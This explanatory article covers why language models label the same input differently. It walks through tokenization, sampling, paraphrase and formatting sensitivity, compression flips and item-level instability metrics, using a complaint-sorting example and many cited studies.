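# Why AI models interpret the same data differently, and how this makes their outputs unstable

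## What does it mean for an AI system to interpret data differently?

Two AI systems, or one system on two occasions, can give different outputs for the same text, record or dataset. A program that sorts customer complaints may label the same message urgent in the morning and routine in the afternoon. Two credit models with the same accuracy may disagree about one applicant. Some differences are faults, while others are reasonable responses to an unclear request or to new information. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what happens between input and output. Most recent research concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

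### From input to answer

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort complaints, and a customer writes, "You charged me twice and my rent is due tomorrow." The company's software puts this message into a prompt, a longer text that also contains an instruction to answer "urgent" or "routine". The prompt usually follows a system prompt, a standing instruction from the company that the customer never sees.

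*Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) explains that the software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, the model's units of input, which are usually smaller than words. "Overcharged" might become "over" and "charged". Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers also known as an embedding. *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes these vectors as representing meaning geometrically, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The network's layers then adjust each vector based on the tokens around it. "Charged" could refer to a battery or a bill, and the nearby word "rent" shifts its vector towards the billing sense.

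At the end of this process the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v))

Here u(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

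The software still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature 0 is the usual name for greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so an early difference can affect everything that follows.

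Classification works the same way. The software compares the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine" as the next token and picks the more probable label. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny disturbance can reverse the label, but if they are 0.95 and 0.05, it would take a much larger one.

An ordinary classifier built for this one job gives the complaint a single score, say between 0 and 1, and labels it urgent if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If the score is near the threshold, a small change in it can change the label.

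All these scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using examples of instructions with good responses and rewards for the outputs developers want. The weights usually stay fixed after release, so *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the system prompt as an input, not as part of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. It describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A company whose complaint sorter changes overnight may therefore be using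 the same weights as before with, for example, a different system prompt.

### What counts as an interpretation

Here, a system's interpretation means the reading of an input that can be inferred from its output. This includes how the system reads the task, such as whether "urgent" means that the customer is angry or that the customer will soon lose money. It also includes how the system reads the content, such as whether "charged me twice" describes one billing error or two separate purchases. The definition only requires that someone can compare outputs, and makes no claim that the system understands anything.

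Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, made such comparisons with three small models. For each model, they varied only the instruction and kept the input and output format fixed. In one experiment, the models labeled pairs of sentences by whether the first supported the second, contradicted it, or left it open. One instruction was neutral, and the other three drew attention to support, contradiction or uncertainty. Depending on the model, 24% to 57% of the pairs received more than one label across the four instructions.

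The changes also followed the emphasis of the instructions. Qwen3-4B, the steadiest of the three models, recognised 81% of the contradictions under the neutral instruction, 97% under the one that stressed contradiction and 54% under the one that stressed uncertainty. In a second experiment, on checking claims against evidence, the instructions changed both the verdicts and the sentences the models selected as evidence. Asking a model for its evidence can therefore reveal differences in interpretation that don't show in the label alone.

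Kim and colleagues designed these prompts to influence the models' answers, so the percentages do not estimate how often answers change in ordinary use. They also wrote only a few prompts by hand, and they acknowledge that future work needs paraphrases to separate the effect of an emphasis from the effect of particular words.

### Where the differences enter

Four things can make AI systems interpret the same data differently: the form and context of the input, the assumptions used to fill gaps in it, the training that produced the model, and the way the computation is run. Any of these can change the label given to the complaint about the double charge.

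Another customer might report the same problem as "Two payments went out and I need the money for rent by tomorrow." The facts are the same, but the tokens differ, and so do the vectors and the final probabilities. Earlier messages in the conversation or a longer system prompt also change the vectors and probabilities. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say that a dependable system has to treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. Many systems respond inconsistently to paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse after a paraphrase, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. The second figure can be higher because a model can swap one wrong answer for another.

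The model also hasn't been told what "urgent" means, whether the customer has other money, or how long a refund takes. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice that determines the right answer. The model has to give one answer anyway. If one model's answers fit a definition of urgency as anger and another's fit a definition of urgency as financial harm, the two will disagree about a polite customer who cannot pay the rent, even though neither has misread the complaint.

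Training can produce disagreement even when the request is clear. Suppose two teams train a complaint sorter on the same 50,000 old messages, and both sorters label 92% of test messages correctly. They can still label the same message differently, because the training data doesn't determine how to treat every possible message. When models of about equal accuracy make conflicting predictions on individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) groups the developers' choices behind such conflicts into three kinds, though most real choices mix all three. Developers make intentional choices because they know the effect, and conventional choices out of habit or convenience. Arbitrary choices have an effect that nobody can predict before training. The standard example is the random seed, the starting number for the generator that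 typically sets the initial weights and shuffles the training examples.

Finally, the same model can produce two different outputs from the same prompt. The obvious reason is sampling. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding, which removes sampling, as deterministic, but in practice rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small, older models. Those figures count changes in the text, and much of the text can change while the label stays the same. For newer models, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports how often five identical runs matched the most common judgment: 0.825 for Mistral Large, 0.900 for GPT-5 and 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5. Each average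 covers only 14 to 16 test items, so the ranking is weak evidence, but the results do indicate that repeats were not perfectly consistent.

### Repeatable, robust and correct

An answer is repeatable if the same model gives it again for an identical input under identical settings. It is robust if it stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. It is correct if it matches the truth or an agreed reference. People often confuse these properties, usually by running a prompt several times, getting the same answer and concluding that it is right.

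Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency and robustness as independent of raw capability. For example, an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect score on their measure of consistent outcomes.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how much repeatability and robustness differ. They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.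 Under greedy decoding, repeated runs differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. A company that tests its complaint sorter by submitting each message twice will therefore tend to underestimate how often customers who word the same complaint differently get inconsistent treatment.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that look up documents before answering. Average accuracy barely changed across three runs, but it fell when people rewrote the questions or made spelling errors. But a stable average is only limited evidence that individual answers are stable. In *CrossProjection* (2026), which tests whether models can match places across different drawings of a building, a model called Terra answered the same 96 inputs twice and scored 46 both times, even though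 ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

The clearest evidence that a model can be consistent without being correct comes from *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a fixed table of gene statistics. Each model had to pick the top 20 genes from a group with borderline results, and the study compared its picks with those of DESeq2, a standard statistical program. Agreement was the number of genes two lists shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Each model gave identical lists over ten runs, a score of 1.00, but agreement with DESeq2 was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude. When a related ranking task was worded in two ways, Claude's lists stayed identical, while Gemini's changed most, with an overlap of only 0.08. These results cover one table and one kind of task, which is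 too little to rank the models in general.

The complaint illustrates the possible combinations. Suppose the company's rule is that a message is urgent if the customer stands to lose money within two days, so the correct label for the complaint is "urgent". A tester submits the original message and nine paraphrases.

| | Correct on the original message | Incorrect on the original message |
|---|---|---|
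| **Stable** | "Urgent" for the original and all nine paraphrases | "Routine" for all ten, because the outputs follow a different rule, such as danger to health |
| **Unstable** | "Urgent" for the original, "routine" for six of the paraphrases | "Routine" for the original, "urgent" for six of the paraphrases |

A test that uses only the original wording cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one. Faghih and colleagues found that, on many questions, the benchmark's single wording gave the opposite result from most of the equivalent wordings. For the median model, this happened on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Stability is easier to measure than correctness because it needs no answer key, which is probably part of why people use it as a substitute.

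### When the answer ought to change

A useful model changes its answer when the relevant facts or instructions change. If the customer adds "the second charge has now disappeared", the label should go from urgent to routine. It should also change if the company rewrites its rule so that only threats to health count as urgent. A spelling mistake, a different greeting or a compliment about the company's new logo should not change the label.

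Probability gives a compact way to state the difference. Extra context c is irrelevant to a complaint x if

P(urgent | x, c) = P(urgent | x)

where P stands for the actual chance that the complaint is urgent under the company's rule, and not for the model's estimate. If the two sides differ, c is evidence, and the answer may have to move. A change of answer counts as a flip, in the sense of an error of stability, only when the altered condition should not have mattered.

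A model can also be wrong because its interpretation stays stable when it should change. *CrossProjection* describes a floor plan with two nearly mirrored bedrooms at opposite ends of a building. The two questions in each pair used different reference points, so the correct bedroom changed between them. A model called Sol picked the same bedroom in all 12 responses, even though the answer letters and colours changed, and so got exactly one question in each pair right.

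It is often disputable whether a change in the input is evidence or noise, because that depends on the task, and an underspecified request doesn't settle it. Suppose the customer writes in capital letters and swears. The anger is evidence if "urgent" means that the company may lose a customer, but irrelevant if it means that money will be lost within two days. Riasat's two gene prompts have this problem. She designed them to be equivalent, but one stressed statistical significance and the other effect size, and she accepts that the difference may have altered the criteria the models were supposed to apply. Some of the change in Gemini's list may have been a correct response to a different instruction.

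## How can average accuracy hide changing answers?

Suppose the company tests its complaint sorter on 100 old messages, adds a paragraph about its new logo to the system prompt, and tests it again. The sorter labels 80 messages correctly in each test, so the net change in accuracy is zero. But the logo paragraph may have caused it to mislabel eight messages it had gotten right, which would give those eight customers the wrong treatment, and to correctly label eight it had gotten wrong. Then 72 messages were right both times, 12 were wrong both times, and 16 changed.

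When two runs each get 80 of 100 messages right, anywhere from 0 to 40 messages could have switched between right and wrong. At the maximum, all 20 messages that were wrong in the first run become right, and 20 others become wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, both on the original wordings and by majority vote across paraphrases, yet the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems.

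### Why gains and losses tend to cancel

A random disturbance should cause more losses than gains, and so lower the score. On a test with four options, any change to a correct answer produces an error, while a change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of landing on the correct option, if the three remaining options are equally likely. There are also usually more correct answers than wrong ones to begin with.

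*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares models with compressed versions that store their weights less precisely to save memory and time. Across six compression methods and seven tests, the compressed models' accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the originals', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On multiple-choice tests, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of changed answers by roughly 20% to 40%.

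The proposed explanation depends on the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Margins are wider when the model is right. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for incorrect ones. Wrong answers therefore change more easily. One 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

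These rates only partly explain why gains and losses balance. If a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, the rates would mean that 30 correct answers became wrong and about 53 wrong answers changed. If a third of those 53 became correct, the model would gain only about 18 correct answers. Dutta and colleagues report that the actual share is typically above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. This is plausible, since a model that narrowly picks the wrong option often has the right one in second place.

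Margins also matter when the input text changes instead of the weights. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French inputs and found that right-to-wrong flips were most common in the quarter of items with the smallest original margins. However, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of lost accuracy. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with confidence between 40% and 50%, average confidence stayed near 46% after heavy alteration, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 33.6%.

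Estimating how many answers compression flips doesn't require an answer key. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with the originals, using a distance called total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If "urgent" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "routine" rises by the same amount, the total variation is 0.02. The share of cases in which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. So a disturbance with an average total variation of 0.05 changes the most probable token in about 5% of cases, whatever happens to accuracy.

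### Measures of change on individual items

Counting flips works when a model gives one definite answer per condition. A model that samples its answers has only a chance of being right, and that chance can shift by any amount. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, therefore start from d(i), the change in the chance of a correct answer on item i. If a model is right in 12 of 20 trials without some irrelevant text and in 6 of 20 with it, the estimate of d(i) is −0.3. The net change is the average of d(i) over all N items. The instability score, or INS, averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction:

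INS = (1/N) Σ |d(i)|

Worst-tail degradation, or WTD, is the average loss among the items that suffered most:

WTD = −(1/m) Σ d(i), summed over the m items with the lowest d(i)

Here m is usually 10% of the items. In the complaint example every d(i) is −1, 0 or 1, so INS is 16/100, or 0.16. The ten worst items are the eight losses and two that didn't change, which gives a WTD of 0.80.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that if G is the total gain and L the total loss, each divided by the number of items, then the net change is G − L and INS is G + L. A reader who has both the net change and INS can work out how much gain and loss cancelled out. For example, if the net change is 0 and INS is 0.16, G and L must both be 0.08.

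INS can also miss some of the variation between irrelevant texts. When a study uses several, d(i) is an average over all of them, so if one text helps on an item and another hurts, their effects cancel before the formula takes the absolute value. INS therefore captures the effect the texts have in common.

Two other measures compare the answers themselves and need no answer key. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, take both from earlier work on predictive multiplicity. The conflict share, which they call ambiguity, is the proportion of items that receive at least two different answers across a set of prompts:

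conflict share = (number of items with two or more different answers) / N

Pairwise agreement, which they call self-consistency, is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts give the same answer to an item. If p(a) is the share of prompts that produce answer a, then

pairwise agreement = Σ p(a)²

The conflict share and the agreement rate can give very different impressions. Suppose an item gets answer A under nine prompts and B under one. It adds as much to the conflict share as an item that splits five to five, yet two independent draws agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, against 50% for the even split. Ganesh and colleagues treat an item as insensitive to the prompt if agreement is at least 0.8, so this item would count as insensitive despite its conflicting answers.

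The conflict share also depends on how many prompts the tester tries, because adding a prompt can create a conflict but never remove one. If each prompt independently has a 10% chance of producing B instead of A, the probability of a conflict is 18% with two prompts, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. The expected agreement between any two prompts stays at 82% however many are tried. A conflict share is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts, and shares from studies that used different numbers aren't directly comparable.

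*Same Question, Different Answers* reports the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one paraphrase. In some cases this share was about 30 percentage points higher than ordinary accuracy, a difference the paper attributes to knowledge that the model failed to retrieve. But lucky guesses could account for some of the difference, because each additional paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

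### The noise floor

Measured instability can be well above zero even when irrelevant text has no effect on a model's chance of answering correctly. If that chance is exactly 50% with or without the text, twenty trials without it might give 11 correct answers and twenty trials with it 8. The accuracy of two such sets differs by about 12.5 percentage points on average. The average difference is about 5 points if the true success rate is 95%, and zero if the model is always right or always wrong.

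These accidental differences mostly cancel in a net change, but they can't cancel in INS because it uses absolute values. They distort WTD more, because it selects the items with the largest losses, including those that did badly by chance. If every question on a test had a true success rate of 50%, the worst tenth would appear to lose about 27 points even if there were no real effect. A measure's noise floor is the value it would show from limited sampling alone.

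Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise from the answers without irrelevant text. For each question, they draw two groups at random from the same 20 answers, treat one as the baseline and the other as the altered condition, and calculate INS and WTD. They do this 1,000 times and subtract the average from the observed value. On one benchmark, noise made up about half of GPT-5.5's observed scores, accounting for 2.2 of 4.6 points for INS and 10.6 of 20.6 points for WTD.

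They also estimated WTD another way, using half of the trials to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave a somewhat higher figure than the subtraction in 31 of 32 comparisons. Reynolds notes that such a split measures the harm to questions that looked worst in half of the data, which aren't necessarily the ones that were actually harmed most. That should make the estimate too low if anything, so the corrected figures probably don't exaggerate the damage.

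With greedy decoding, the only noise left comes from the computation itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of flips caused by compression, measures this noise by rerunning the uncompressed model with inputs grouped and ordered differently and counting the answers that change.

Noise also limits what we can conclude from a stable average. With 16 flips among 100 messages, the standard error of the net change is √16/100, or 4 points, so an observed change of zero is compatible with a true loss or gain of several points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in individual answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can therefore make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, both pairing results by question and averaging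 repeated answers reduced the smallest difference a typical comparison could detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### An experiment with meaningless text

To create context that could not help with a question, Zhang and colleagues built a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed strings that are common in English. They used this vocabulary to make ten contexts, each 10,000 tokens long (about 21,000 characters). They put each context in a separate message between the system prompt and the question.

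The questions came from four benchmarks. Two are multiple choice: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very difficult expert questions, and SimpleQA Verified has questions with short factual answers. The study used 500 questions from each benchmark except GPQA, which had only 190 available. Eight models answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, all at temperature 1.0. A ninth model graded the answers. Six of the eight ran without reasoning, the extra text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Reasoning can't be switched off in the last two models in the table, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

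Each cell gives the net change, INS and WTD in percentage points, with the noise floor already subtracted from INS and WTD.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
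| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

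Gains and losses cancel out most clearly for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Its overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by only 1.8 points overall, but its chance of answering correctly fell by more than half on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

Cancellation doesn't explain every cell. DeepSeek's INS on SimpleQA is 6.9 and its net change is −5.9, so nearly all of the movement was loss. On GPQA, most of Gemini's movement was gain. Low values on HLE partly reflect low scores, since GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of those questions right without context and so had few correct answers to lose. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's INS is smaller than its net change, which is impossible for the raw values by definition. Subtracting noise causes this, which shows that the corrected figures can be rough.

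One affected question asked for the value of 22 / 2 + 9. Without the pseudo-words, GPT-5.4 first chose the wrong option, 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and switched. With the pseudo-words, it also began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another question asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, though some of the options weren't vowels. GPT-5.4 chose Z without the pseudo-words and the correct answer, E, with them. When another model classified a wider sample of GPT-5.4's MMLU-Pro answers, calculation errors made up 62% of the new mistakes but only 37% of the corrected ones.

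### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found that the 10% of questions where results improved most and the 10% where they worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. A model can therefore be steady on most of a test and very unreliable on the rest.

Different models were unreliable on different questions. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The overlap between two models' most degraded tenths of MMLU-Pro questions, calculated as for Riasat's gene lists, was 0.09, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Noisy measurements could hide a real correlation, so the study correlated each model's changes on one half of the trials with its changes on the other half. On MMLU-Pro these correlations averaged 0.73, which implies enough reliability for a true correlation of 0.30 between two models to appear as at least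 0.22.

The fragile questions are hard to identify in advance. Three models rated how ambiguous each question was, but their ratings had no relation to the changes in GPT-5.4's answers. Questions that GPT-5.4 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without context tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.21, which fits the finding about narrow margins. But this uncertainty gave almost no indication of whether the answers would get better or worse.

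*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) found more similarity between models than Zhang and colleagues did. It tested ten models on 425 items that depend on supplied documents, and instability had a correlation of 0.187 across models (95% interval 0.102 to 0.278). In a small follow-up comparison, some of this correlation appeared to come from shared infrastructure rather than the models. The two studies used different tasks and also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues included the direction of each change in their correlation, so two models that changed in opposite directions on the same question didn't count as similar. Together, the results suggest that fragile items overlap a little between models, but not enough to predict one model's failures from another's.

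### Context length, reasoning and training

GPT-5.4's answers were also unstable when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pseudo-words with random real tokens, random web pages, or a conversation in which the model had already answered other questions. The conversation produced the highest INS, perhaps because it most resembled the task. For this one model, the changes under different kinds of context had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a question affected by one kind of irrelevant text is somewhat more likely to be affected by another.

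Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. Longer contexts generally had a larger effect, although GPT-5.5's WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short contexts would therefore be of little use for predicting which questions a model will fail in a long conversation.

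Reasoning reduced the problem. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD and raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce WTD further. Asking GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step cut its WTD on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, its WTD fell only from 11.8 to 7.6 points, probably because working through a problem helps more with a sum than with a fact the model can't recall.

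To see when the instability arises, the researchers used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. The researchers could read the probability of the correct option directly, so there was no sampling noise to correct. INS and WTD emerged during pretraining as the 7B model became more capable. They jumped early in midtraining, a later phase that uses more selective data, and then settled at a lower level.

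During post-training, fine-tuning on example responses changed accuracy only modestly but increased instability substantially. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, improved accuracy and increased instability further. Instability also rose with post-training in two other model families. Between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 12B, MMLU accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5% and WTD rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy barely changed, but WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

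The cause of the increase isn't clear. Part of it may come from greater confidence, since a model that puts nearly all of its probability on one option will show a larger change when it switches. The training data may also matter. Three copies of Olmo 3 with the same pretraining but different midtraining data ended with INS values between 5.2 and 6.9, though Zhang and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational.

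The main results have three limits. People don't normally put 10,000 tokens of random letters before a question, so the exact figures don't estimate how often answers change in ordinary use. Most of the models also ran without reasoning, which is unusual for hard exam questions and makes the instability look worse than it would with even a little reasoning. Finally, tail estimates require many answers and are still imprecise. Testing one model on 500 questions takes 20,000 answers, but WTD uses only 50 of those questions, and only 19 questions for GPQA. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the 95% interval for WTD before noise correction ran from 49 to 79 points.

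### One average, several possible states

Reynolds uses these measures to argue about what a test result can support. He imagines three sets of 100 items, each with a net change of zero. In state A, no item changes. In state B, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20. State C also has no changes, but ten of its items have an expected loss of 0.80 in both conditions.

| | Net change | INS | WTD | Expected loss on the ten worst items |
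|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not specified as high |
| **State B** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Not specified as high |
| **State C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 in both conditions |

The net change can't distinguish between states A, B and C. INS and WTD measure only change, so they can identify state B but can't distinguish A from C. A sorter that mislabels the same ten urgent complaints before and after the new logo gets a perfect INS. In a simulation with known success rates, Reynolds confirmed that the two kinds of harm can differ greatly in size. The estimated worst-tail change was 0.0013, while the estimated loss on the riskiest items was 0.79.

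To show that state B occurs in practice, Reynolds recalculated the results of Zhang and colleagues. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change was 0.68 points in either direction, while the median INS was 6.78 points. Subtracting the noise floors to account for sampling noise lowers the median INS to about 4.0 points, still roughly six times the net change. Reynolds notes that the combinations share questions and related models, so they aren't 32 independent confirmations.

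Reynolds argues more broadly that two sound results don't necessarily lead to a sound conclusion when combined. A developer may correctly report that irrelevant text leaves average accuracy unchanged, and a company may correctly find that its staff catch most labelling errors in a sample of complaints. The company still can't tell from these results whether its staff tend to miss the messages whose labels change when irrelevant text is added. It would need results for individual items, which nobody can recover from a published average. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep item-level outputs and scores, along with the prompts and model version, and to give independent auditors access where the data are too sensitive to publish.

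## Why do wording, format and surrounding text change the answer?

An extra space, a capital letter or a misspelling can change a model's answer because it changes the tokens that the model receives. If the customer types "chraged" instead of "charged", the software may cut the word into three tokens, such as "ch", "rag" and "ed", rather than the single token it uses for the correct spelling. Some of this difference carries through the layers to the scores for "urgent" and "routine".

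Surrounding text also affects the answer by shifting the vectors. Whether the label changes depends on the size and direction of the shift and on how narrow the margin was.

### From a change in the text to a change in the scores

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put these steps into a formula. Let h₀ be the vector that represents the original prompt at some layer, and h₁ the vector for a reworded prompt with the same meaning. Let π(y | h) be the probability that the rest of the network gives to answer y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives

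log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a vector that records how steeply the log probability changes in each direction. A shift in the direction of g raises the probability of the answer, a shift in the opposite direction lowers it, and a shift at right angles to g has almost no effect. The product can't be larger than the two lengths multiplied together, so, apart from the error of the approximation,

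|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.01 and the two prompts' vectors are 40 apart. The limit is then 0.4, so the probability could fall by a factor of about 1.5. If "urgent" started at 0.51, it could drop to 0.34, making "routine" the more likely answer. If it started at 0.95, it could only drop to 0.64 and would still be the more likely answer.

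Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 open models with at most 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates and 500 items from each of five datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the two still rose. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

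Typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, because a typing error breaks up a word's usual tokens while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Changing the order of the tokens in a template also had more effect than replacing one of them with a synonym. However, a paraphrase that shifts the vector along the gradient can change the answer more than a typing error that shifts it further in a direction that has little effect on the answer.

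The paper's explanation of why the vectors separate is less well supported. Liu and Chu compare the language models with an image classifier, whose layers gradually draw pictures of the same class together, and conclude that language models lack this clustering. However, they scaled the image classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for the language models, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Some of the growth in distance could therefore come from the vectors getting longer rather than from the prompts becoming less alike.

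The approximation is also reliable only for small shifts, but the main finding is that the shifts are large. Even if the limit on the change in probability is high, the actual change can be small. Liu and Chu did run a more direct test, forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. But some reduction was to be expected, because wording can affect the output only through the vectors.

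### Tracing a format change through the layers

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, tested prompt changes that leave every word in place. They varied whether a space came before labels such as "Question", whether the label was in capitals, and whether a space followed the colon, which gave eight formats. When asked what machines can do that humans cannot, GPT-4o with greedy decoding answered "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work", depending on the format.

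One study tested seven models on five datasets and measured how often their answers conflicted across eight formats. On a set of commonsense questions, the rate was 7% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic word problems, it rose to 13% and 75% respectively when the models wrote out their reasoning without having seen any examples. A long solution has many steps at which a small difference can change the result.

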